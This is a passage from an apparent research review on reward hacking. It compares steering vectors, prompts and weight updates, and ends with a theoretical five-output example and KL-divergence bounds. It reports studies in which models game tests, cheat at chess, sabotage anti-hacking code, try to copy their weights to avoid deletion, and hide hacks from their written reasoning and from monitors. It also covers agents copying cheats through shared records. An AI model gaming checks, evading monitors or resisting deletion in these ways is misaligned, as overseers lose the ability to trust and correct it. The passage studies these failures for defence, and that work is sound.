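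The forecast ranked side effects more accurately than ordinary cosine similarity did, with a rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28. For the 10 percent of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast was worse at predicting the size of effects. Knowing which behaviors usually react strongly to steering was a better way to identify the largest effects. These tests also covered only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could measure reliably.

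The AI judge's ratings are also open to doubt. A second AI model's ratings closely matched them, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviors, so the forecast may partly predict what AI judges detect.

### Vectors trained on a reward

The experiments so far mostly used vectors that were not trained on a reward. To see how much of the gain from full retraining such vectors can match, Sinii and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning and compared the two methods in 16 combinations of model, training problems and test. The vectors matched or beat retraining in six and usually came within a few points in the rest. On grade-school math, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 66 to 87 percent with either method. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, which leaves little room for exploits.

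*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) uses a less reliable reward. The model answers each problem several times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common. Taking more samples makes this reward more reliable only when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, more samples make training more likely to reward the wrong answer.

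Vectors with about 100,000 numbers in total still raised Qwen2.5-7B's true accuracy on MATH-500 from 46 to 77 percent, about the same as retraining all the weights. Most of that gain was available without training, since returning the model's most common answer gave 73 percent. The vectors also raised accuracy from 46 to 71 percent on 4,500 problems not used in training. The reward was right often enough on these problems for accuracy to improve, and training stopped after 200 steps.

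Image generators provide the closest evidence about a learned proxy. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors for a frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximize PickScore, a model of human preferences. The vectors had 65 times fewer parameters than a LoRA adapter trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward, but raised PickScore slightly more. As with noise optimization, freezing the weights didn't keep the proxy score from rising.

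Raters gave the steered pictures a win rate of 62 percent against the base model's and 52 percent against the retrained model's, so this training hadn't yet made people like the pictures less than the base model's.

In another experiment, Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. One PickScore model had lost much of the base model's color and variety, and the vectors reproduced both losses almost exactly. The table gives each quantity as a share of the base model's.

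| Quantity | Retrained model | Frozen model with fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in color | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Variety among pictures for the same prompt | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A frozen model can therefore have the same side effects as a retrained one. But these vectors copied a model that already had those side effects. Measuring color and variety in images made with vectors trained directly on PickScore would show whether the side effects also appear without copying.

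Vectors seem more limited when a model has to learn something new. For six invented people whom the generator had never seen, fitted vectors captured 68 to 83 percent of the likeness learned through fine-tuning, while a LoRA adapter of the same size captured 81 to 91 percent. But a model may be able to exploit a flawed reward using only tendencies it already has, such as writing at length or muting its colors.

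None of these experiments tracks both the proxy reward and an independent measure as training continues, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A direct test would train vectors and a LoRA addition against a judge known to favor long answers, continue well past the point where training helps, and compare true reward at equal proxy reward. It could also show whether lowering α on a vector that exploits the judge removes the padding before the useful changes or reduces both together.

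### What a vector's label leaves out

A vector is easy to store, remove and adjust. A reviewer can test it at several strengths and see how each behavior changes, which a fixed prompt doesn't allow. A reviewer can also scale a LoRA addition this way, as Lowet and Kurzeja did.

A vector's label doesn't reliably indicate its other effects. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a comparison set of vectors on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values, and these vectors made the model easier to talk into harmful answers. A reviewer who saw only the label "careful work" would have had no reason to expect that, or to expect from the label "hallucination" that reversing Raj's vector would also increase hallucination.

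Some tools can partly interpret the numbers in a steering vector. Sinii and colleagues compared each vector with the directions that make the model produce particular words. In one Llama model trained on math, a vector near the end pointed toward words such as "because" and "therefore", one in the middle toward words about correctness, and an early one toward programming terms and the names of people and places. An AI model sorted the words into themes, and almost any such list can easily be given a plausible explanation afterward. The comparison also ignores how later layers change the vector.

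A large component of a steering vector can contribute little to its effect. Meral and colleagues examined vectors that improved the lettering in generated pictures. The eight directions along which the base model's hidden states vary most accounted for 64 percent of the squared length of the vectors acting on the text tokens. Keeping only the part of each vector along these directions preserved 8 percent of the improvement, and removing that part did not reduce the improvement. Two training runs reached nearly the same improvement with vectors whose cosine similarity was only 0.33.

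A reviewer therefore learns more by testing a vector than by inspecting it, but thorough testing requires many answers from the model. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 per model to cover their 67 behaviors. Their forecast is most useful for deciding which behaviors to test first.

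## Whether a learned shortcut spreads to other behavior

An exploit does limited harm if the model uses it only on the task with the flawed score. The strongest argument against weight updates is that a model that learns one narrow fault can start to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social issues, and some said they wanted to rule over humanity.

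*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports had the same effect in models from several developers. Even a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, was enough, so making a weight update small doesn't keep its effects narrow. An affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions, which distinguishes this change from an ordinary loss of safety training.

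Few developers would train a model on insecure code or harmful advice, but many train on scores that a model can exploit. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether harmless reward hacking spreads in the same way. Its dataset has 1,073 short conversations covering 35 low-stakes tasks. In each conversation, a user asks for something, such as a poem or a simple function, and explains how the answer will be scored. The reply is poor work that scores well, such as text stuffed with polite phrases when the score counts them. GPT-4o wrote the conversations and, in a second pass, removed any with harmful or dishonest replies.

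Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on this dataset, and the models began to exploit scoring methods that were new to them. They preferred graders likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write their own reward function, they tended to produce one that always gave the maximum score. In a chess test where the model could tamper with the game's software, the trained model tried to cheat 94 percent of the time, even when the prompt didn't suggest it. But when the prompt did ask for a hack, training had lowered the model's success rate from 27 to 8 percent.

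GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model trained in the study, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it tried to copy its weights more often.

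However, training only on the coding hacks caused no emergent misalignment. It appeared only when the hacks covered a wide variety of tasks, and diluting them heavily with ordinary conversations didn't prevent it. Another caveat is that the models learned from examples someone else had written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model usually finds an exploit by trial and error.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

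In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. One hack made a program exit early with a signal the tests counted as success.

Tests of saved versions of the model covered chat questions, scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or smuggle out data, and a realistic programming job. Misalignment scores rose on all these tests at about the point in training when successful hacks passed 2 percent. In the programming job, the model tried to sabotage code intended to prevent reward hacking. Two released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored zero on the same tests.

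Standard safety training afterward only partly helped. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem.

Anthropic's model became misaligned after training on checkable programming tasks, which weakens the case for treating code as an exception. Taylor and colleagues had taken their coding result as some evidence that reinforcement learning on such tasks might avoid broader misalignment. The experiments differed in the model, the training method and the hacks, so they don't show which difference mattered. Golechha, Black and Bloom released the code and some of the trained models from their UK AI Security Institute follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, so researchers outside Anthropic can investigate further.

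### Shortcuts that the reasoning no longer mentions

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to catch these hacks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs. But when they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimized strongly, the model kept hacking and stopped revealing its intent.

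Google caused a similar problem by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
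|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning led the model to mention hacking less.

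An auditor who had read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. Auditing a trained model therefore also requires checking its solutions independently and comparing the number of hacks found there with the number mentioned in the reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that penalizing only a model's final actions, and not its reasoning, can also lead it to conceal hacks.

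Freezing the weights rules out this kind of training effect, but a prompt optimizer could still add a readable instruction telling the model not to mention shortcuts.

### Inducing misalignment with a steering vector

If emergent misalignment required a weight update, freezing the weights would prevent it. Cao and colleagues tested this by extracting the effect of a weight update as a steering vector and adding it to a frozen model:

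1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, using LoRA, on 6,000 examples of insecure code.
2. Give the original model and the copy the same programming requests, and record their hidden states.
3. Average the difference between the two at each layer.
4. Add three times this difference to the original model's hidden states at a few middle layers, while it reads a request and writes the first three tokens of its answer.

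Each model then received 313 harmful requests unrelated to the training examples. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Frozen, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
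| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The vector did more damage than fine-tuning in every model, perhaps because it tripled the average change that fine-tuning had made. Elsewhere, the paper gives 33.6 percent for what appears to be the same setting for Qwen3.5-27B, so the exact size of that model's gap is uncertain. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant programming material than the fine-tuned models' did, which could make the source of the problem harder to recognize.

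The test measured compliance with harmful requests, not the spontaneous hostility that Betley and colleagues found in answers to open-ended questions. The results are therefore better evidence that a vector can weaken refusals across many subjects than that it reproduces the full range of behavior called emergent misalignment.

The effect depended heavily on steering strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, with the vector added to the first 16 layers, the rate was 0.3 percent at a strength of 1, 8.6 percent at 2 and 37.4 percent at 2.5. Testing only the weakest setting would have revealed almost no problem. The rate then fell to 12.8 percent at 3 and zero at 5, but this didn't mean the model had become safe again, because only 4 of its 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent.

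The rate also depended on which layers were steered. It was 33.6 percent for layers 22 to 25 of the model's 64, 14.4 percent for layers 21 to 24, and 0.3 percent for layers 24 and 25 alone. Cao and colleagues conclude that later layers don't produce the effect, but the last setting also steered half as many layers, which could account for some of the drop.

A control experiment gives some support for freezing the model. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code, and the resulting vector produced no harmful answers. But the model fine-tuned on the same secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9 percent of the requests. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals even though the data was harmless, and the vector didn't have this side effect. About half of the 19.8 percent rate after insecure-code training may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure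 examples.

The harmful vectors were copied from a retrained model, so they don't show that a frozen model would develop the fault without one. Other studies in Cao and colleagues' review produced the fault without retraining. Dunefsky and Cohan optimized a vector directly to make a model write vulnerable code, and the vector also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues produced broad misalignment by putting narrow examples in the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of their vectors spread little between subjects. Freezing the weights thus doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment, though the effect lasts only while the model receives the vector or the examples.

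### Cheating through a shared record

A frozen model can also pick up a shortcut from other agents' work. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer. Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, all with fixed weights.

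Agents based on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of teammates' earlier code, each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, a third of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among lone agents shown that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

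Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid's two explanations are that an "accepted" label may act as permission and that the code itself shows a way to pass an otherwise impossible test. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the code.

The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second one for which the shared file was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. Both problems were programming tasks with faulty tests, so the agents were repeating the same shortcut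 on a new problem, not showing the broad change of behavior seen in emergent misalignment.

Cheating could still reach many agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors, none of it labeled "accepted." On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent where they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

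The timing of a warning also mattered. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was already marked as accepted.

The choice of base model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that one developer's models are safer in general.

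A similar spread occurred among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a way to make unproven conjectures pass the grader and saved the method in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

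The cause of the spread is harder to establish outside a controlled experiment. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by assigning some agents to see a cheat and others not to.

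### Preventing hacks during reinforcement learning

Defenders of weight updates can reply that a hack can't spread to other behavior if the model never learns it. To compare several ways of preventing a model from learning a hack, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could replace the function that tested its code with one that always passed. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of answers. Without any safeguard, hacking rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning and occurred in about 79 percent of answers after 200 steps.

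Both safeguards used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. The penalty took reward away from flagged answers, while screening left them out of the weight update. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about zero with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening. Models trained with either safeguard also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

Real monitors make mistakes. The researchers tried a probe that checks the model's activations for signs of hacking, and an AI judge that read the answers. They trained the model three times with each combination.

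| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | About 80% | No hacking in the final model | Hacking took over in one run |
| AI judge | About 50% | Some protection, but much less learning | Hacking took over in two runs |

The judge caught most hacks but also flagged many honest answers, which explains its low accuracy and much of the lost learning. But a monitor's accuracy alone didn't predict how well it protected against hacking. When the researchers made a perfect monitor wrong 10 percent of the time, hacking took over in one of three runs with the penalty, even though this monitor was more accurate than the probe.

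The size of the penalty helps explain that failure. A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and the penalty was 3 points. A hack that the monitor caught therefore earned 0.5, and one that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more on problems the model couldn't solve. The penalty would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points, to reverse that.

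Training can also teach a model to evade the monitor. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. These runs were too few to establish that evasion caused the decline.

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. Developers add a statement to the training prompt that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, then remove it before the model is used. On Qwen3-4B, this gave only modest protection against hacking. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

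MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation for a different purpose, to stop hacking from leading to other misbehavior. Adding a single line to the training prompt was enough. They suspect that pretraining teaches a model to associate reward hacking with misalignment, so learning to hack also makes it more misaligned in general. Describing the hack as acceptable breaks the association. Permission to hack encouraged Vaid's frozen agents to cheat, but during training it kept cheating from spreading into other misbehavior.

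The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objects that a measure that depends on prompt wording is not a fix. The uneven results on Qwen3-4B partly support this objection, but they measure how often the model hacked, not whether the hacking spread. Unlike an ordinary instruction, inoculation also changes what the model learns, and the benefit remains after developers remove the text.

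### Undoing the change

Deleting an instruction from a prompt takes effect with the next request. A cheat in a shared record is harder to remove, because other agents may already have copied it into their own code, notes or libraries. When Vaid left the cheat in the record but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. Starting fresh agents with a clean record should remove more of the influence, because little of it survived in the notes alone.

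A steering vector stops working as soon as the program stops adding it to the model's activations. But developers may keep vectors in a library and reuse them for many kinds of request, so they also have to remove a harmful vector from the library. Safety tests need to run the model with the vector applied, since testing the model without it would not reveal the problem.

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of earlier weights, can erase a lot of useful learning. For Qwen3-4B, returning to a checkpoint from before hacking rose sharply would discard more than half of the training. Developers sometimes accept such losses. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had been trained too strongly to please its users, as Taylor and colleagues recall.

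Developers also have to know which checkpoint is clean. Anthropic's misaligned model behaved well in chat, and the model in Google's training run mentioned fewer of its hacks as training went on, so a reviewer of either model could have picked a checkpoint that was already affected. Developers can't rely on further training instead of returning to a clean checkpoint, because Anthropic's model still misbehaved in agent tasks after chat-based safety training.

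None of these steps removes what the model has already written. Taylor and colleagues warn that reward hacking could pass to new models trained on the outputs of a model that hacks. A frozen agent's cheat could enter another model's weights in the same way if developers train that model on the agent's accepted work. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

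## An exact comparison on a five-output example

The experiments so far differ in their models, tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a method did badly because of how it works or because of what it optimized. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi removes those differences by applying stand-ins for weight updates, selection and prompts to the same five-output problem. The paper presents a theoretical framework and a calculation, but no new experiments on language models.

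### Five outputs and two flawed scores

The imaginary model can produce only five outputs, and the optimizer uses one of two proxy rewards.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best output is c. Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs but greatly overrates d and e, which the base model rarely produces. Proxy B is nearly right about every output except a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base model's outputs. The base model's average true reward is 0.3085.

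Selection is ordinary best-of-n. The reward-tilted distribution stands in for weight updates, with a strength λ = 1/β that runs from 0 to 20. It leaves out everything that can go wrong in training.

The stand-in for prompts uses the factor exp(t·f) instead of exp(λr), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e. The optimizer can choose only t, between −2 and 2, so it moves all five outputs together in fixed proportions. The stand-in represents a method with few options and a limited budget. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

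### An error on rare outputs

The best-of-n probabilities depend on running totals of the base probabilities, added in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Under proxy A, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. Best-of-n selects an output with probability equal to its running total to the power n, minus the previous total to the power n. With eight draws, it selects c with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.8⁸, or 55 percent, and e with probability 4 percent. With 1,000 draws, the probability of selecting e is over 99 percent.

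| Method under proxy A | Setting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | n = 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Weight stand-in | λ = 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Weight stand-in | λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Prompt stand-in | t = 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Best-of-n and the weight stand-in both raise the true reward and then lower it, peaking at about n = 8 and λ = 6. The prompt stand-in ends with the highest true reward of the three, 0.60, but it stops at a much lower proxy reward. At a proxy reward of about 0.79, the true reward is 0.68 for best-of-9, 0.67 for the weight stand-in and 0.60 for the prompt stand-in. At 0.92, best-of-51 and the weight stand-in both have a true reward just under 0.40, so in this example the frozen model is no safer than the updated one at equal proxy reward.

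The limit on t protects the prompt stand-in. If t could go up to 5, the optimizer would choose 5, and the true reward would fall to 0.29, below the base model's.

### An error on a common output

Under proxy B, any amount of selection lowers the true reward. Best-of-2 lowers it from 0.31 to 0.18, and best-of-8 lowers it to 0.003, because output a is so common that eight draws almost always include it. The weight stand-in's true reward falls to 0.095 at λ = 20.

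The prompt stand-in's true reward falls to 0.04, at a proxy reward of 0.87. Its limited budget doesn't help, because the exploit is already common. Having few options also lowers its true reward. Proxy B scores c almost as high as a, so the weight stand-in can favor both, and its true reward is about 0.19 at the same proxy reward. The prompt stand-in can make a more likely only by making c less likely, which reduces the probability of c from 16 percent to about half a percent.

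The prompt stand-in moved 1.22 nats from the base model under proxy A, and its true reward nearly doubled. Under proxy B it moved only 0.44 nats but lost most of its true reward.

### What distance from the base model can establish

Wahi proves two modest results about the proxy gap, which is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. One assumes a known curve that gives the largest possible gap at each KL divergence and never falls as the divergence grows. A method that stays within a given divergence then can't have a gap larger than the curve's value at that divergence. This is only an upper bound, so a method with a higher bound may still have a smaller gap.

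If one method can produce every distribution that another can, its largest possible gap is at least as big as the other's. In the five-output example, an optimizer free to choose all five probabilities could match any result of best-of-n or the prompt stand-in, and its largest possible gap is 0.9 under either proxy. Whether real weight updates can reproduce everything a prompt can do depends on the model and the training method. A search over more possibilities can also miss an exploit that a narrower search finds quickly.

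A three-output example shows why distance alone doesn't rank methods. The base model gives each output a probability of one third, every output has a true reward of 0, and the proxy wrongly gives the middle one a reward of 1. Each method can either keep the base model or switch to one alternative:

| Method | Alternative distribution | KL divergence of the alternative | Largest gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
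| Far-moving | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 nats | 0.33, by keeping the base model |
| Near-moving | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 nats | 0.40 |

The far-moving method can travel about twenty times as far, but its only move leads away from the proxy's error.

### A limit on added error

Controlling KL divergence does limit how much worse the gap can get if the proxy's errors are bounded. Let M be the width of the range that contains the proxy's error on every output. Then

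change in the gap ≤ M · √(KL/2).

The average of a quantity with range M can differ between two distributions by at most M times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

Under proxy B, the errors run from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95. At the prompt stand-in's 0.44 nats, the limit on the gap's growth is 0.44, and the gap grew by 0.39. Under proxy A, M is 1 and the limit at 1.22 nats is 0.78, but the gap grew by 0.20.

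The inequality doesn't limit the gap that existed before optimization, which was already 0.44 under proxy B. It guarantees a higher true reward only when the proxy reward rises by more than the limit. Best-of-8 under proxy A raised the proxy reward by 0.48, below its limit of 0.75, so the inequality can't confirm the improvement that occurred. At 2 nats the limit equals M, so it rules nothing out. When M is 1, the inequality guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the divergence is below 0.02 nats.

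### When errors have no upper limit

If the proxy's errors are unbounded, M is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound. A tighter KL limit may not help either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed rewards by moving a little probability onto outputs with very high scores.

Suppose the chance that an output's proxy error exceeds t is 1/t³. A retrained model could raise the total probability of such outputs to 10/t. Each has an error above t, so together they would add about 10 points or more to the average proxy reward, whatever t is.

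| Error threshold t | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

The divergence shrinks toward zero while the proxy gain remains. Nearly all the other answers are unchanged, so the true reward doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a larger fixed KL allowance wouldn't help much. More extreme hacks use more of the allowance, so the model has to reduce divergence elsewhere, and reducing ordinary quality would lower the proxy reward less than hacking less often would.

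If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty can instead raise the true reward without limit. Real errors probably aren't independent of quality, which may explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models usually look light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A language model that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. A stronger search might find worse cases. Capping the reward removes the problem in principle, but it can create an error where extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's losses.

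Another remedy is to replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that this limits the proxy reward a model can gain. The paper also tests this by training a small language model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it typically rose and leveled off. Part of the benefit may come from weaker optimization, because all the penalties had the same weight and the Rényi versions are never smaller than KL.

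This defense also works for frozen models. For the Rényi divergence of order 2, the best distribution follows the same rule as Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection.

### Why a limit on edits is not a limit on behavior

Developers of prompt optimizers often limit edits instead of KL divergence. The production system in Wahi's earlier paper rejected any change with more than two instruction edits or more than one new example. Such a rule makes memorized test cases accumulate more slowly and keeps each change short enough to review. But one edit can replace a large block of text, small edits add up over many rounds, and a single sentence can contain a complete exploit.

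Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tested how much the kind of edit made to a question affects an agent's answer. They used agents based on ten language models and either reworded the questions or changed their layout, order or irrelevant details. All the edits were meant to preserve the correct answer. With the size of the edits matched, rewording changed the agents' final answers about 20 percentage points more often than the other edits did. Without the Qwen models, the difference was 11 points. A small Qwen model wrote the rewordings, and some of them may have subtly changed the question despite an automatic check.

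*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a prompt could substantially change how often a misaligned model gave malicious answers. Two existing measures of the resulting change in the model's activations didn't reliably predict this effect, but a linear direction that the researchers trained did.

Developers therefore have to run the model to limit how much its behavior changes. They can compare its answers before and after an edit, using a fixed set of requests withheld from the optimizer. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can also estimate the KL divergence.

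### When one method feeds another

Practical systems often optimize a prompt, select among the resulting answers and then train on the selected ones. Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in 10,000 and earns the highest proxy score. Best-of-100 would return it about 1 percent of the time, or 63 percent of the time if an optimized prompt made it 100 times as common. A model trained to imitate the answers selected with the optimized prompt would then produce the exploit in about 63 percent of single draws, without the prompt or the selection.

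Best-of-n's guarantees apply only relative to the prompted model. In this example, selection makes the exploit 63 times as common as in the prompted model, within the 100-fold limit, but 6,300 times as common as in the original model. The KL divergences of the two steps also don't add up to the total divergence from the original model. If we consider only whether the exploit appears, the prompt moves the distribution by 0.04 nats and selection moves it by 2.27, but the final distribution is 5.18 nats from the original.

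*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar buildup in an experiment on arithmetic puzzles. The model writes a solution in one file and can also edit the file that tests it. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to.

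When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Before applying reinforcement learning to the other six, they fine-tuned them on examples that included cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the cheats before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true reward of any defense tested. This filter worked well partly because a program can check the arithmetic exactly.

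Removing answers that visibly cheat doesn't always stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every answer that hacked, and trained a model on the rest without that prompt. The model hacked more after training. Half of the remaining reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32 percent included a stated intention to pass the tests, so the model could have learned from them to focus on the tests even though the final answers were honest.

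The training data might not mention the task. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, optimized a steering vector that made a frozen Qwen model cheat at chess. They had the steered model continue lists of numbers, then trained an unsteered copy on 100,000 of these continuations. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from models without the cheating vector cheated in at most 7.3 percent.

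The copy learned from the steered model's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. It also started from the same base model. In a separate test by Dubiński and colleagues, a letter-counting skill didn't pass from Qwen to a different base model. Still, a reviewer who read all 100,000 lists would have found nothing about chess or cheating.

Distillation can also amplify a fault. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher model's ratings of their own answers. Some bad answers were rare at first, but training made them common because the teacher overrated them. Excluding those answers from training let the students recover, and starting from a cleaner student avoided the collapse.

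### Defenses that carry over

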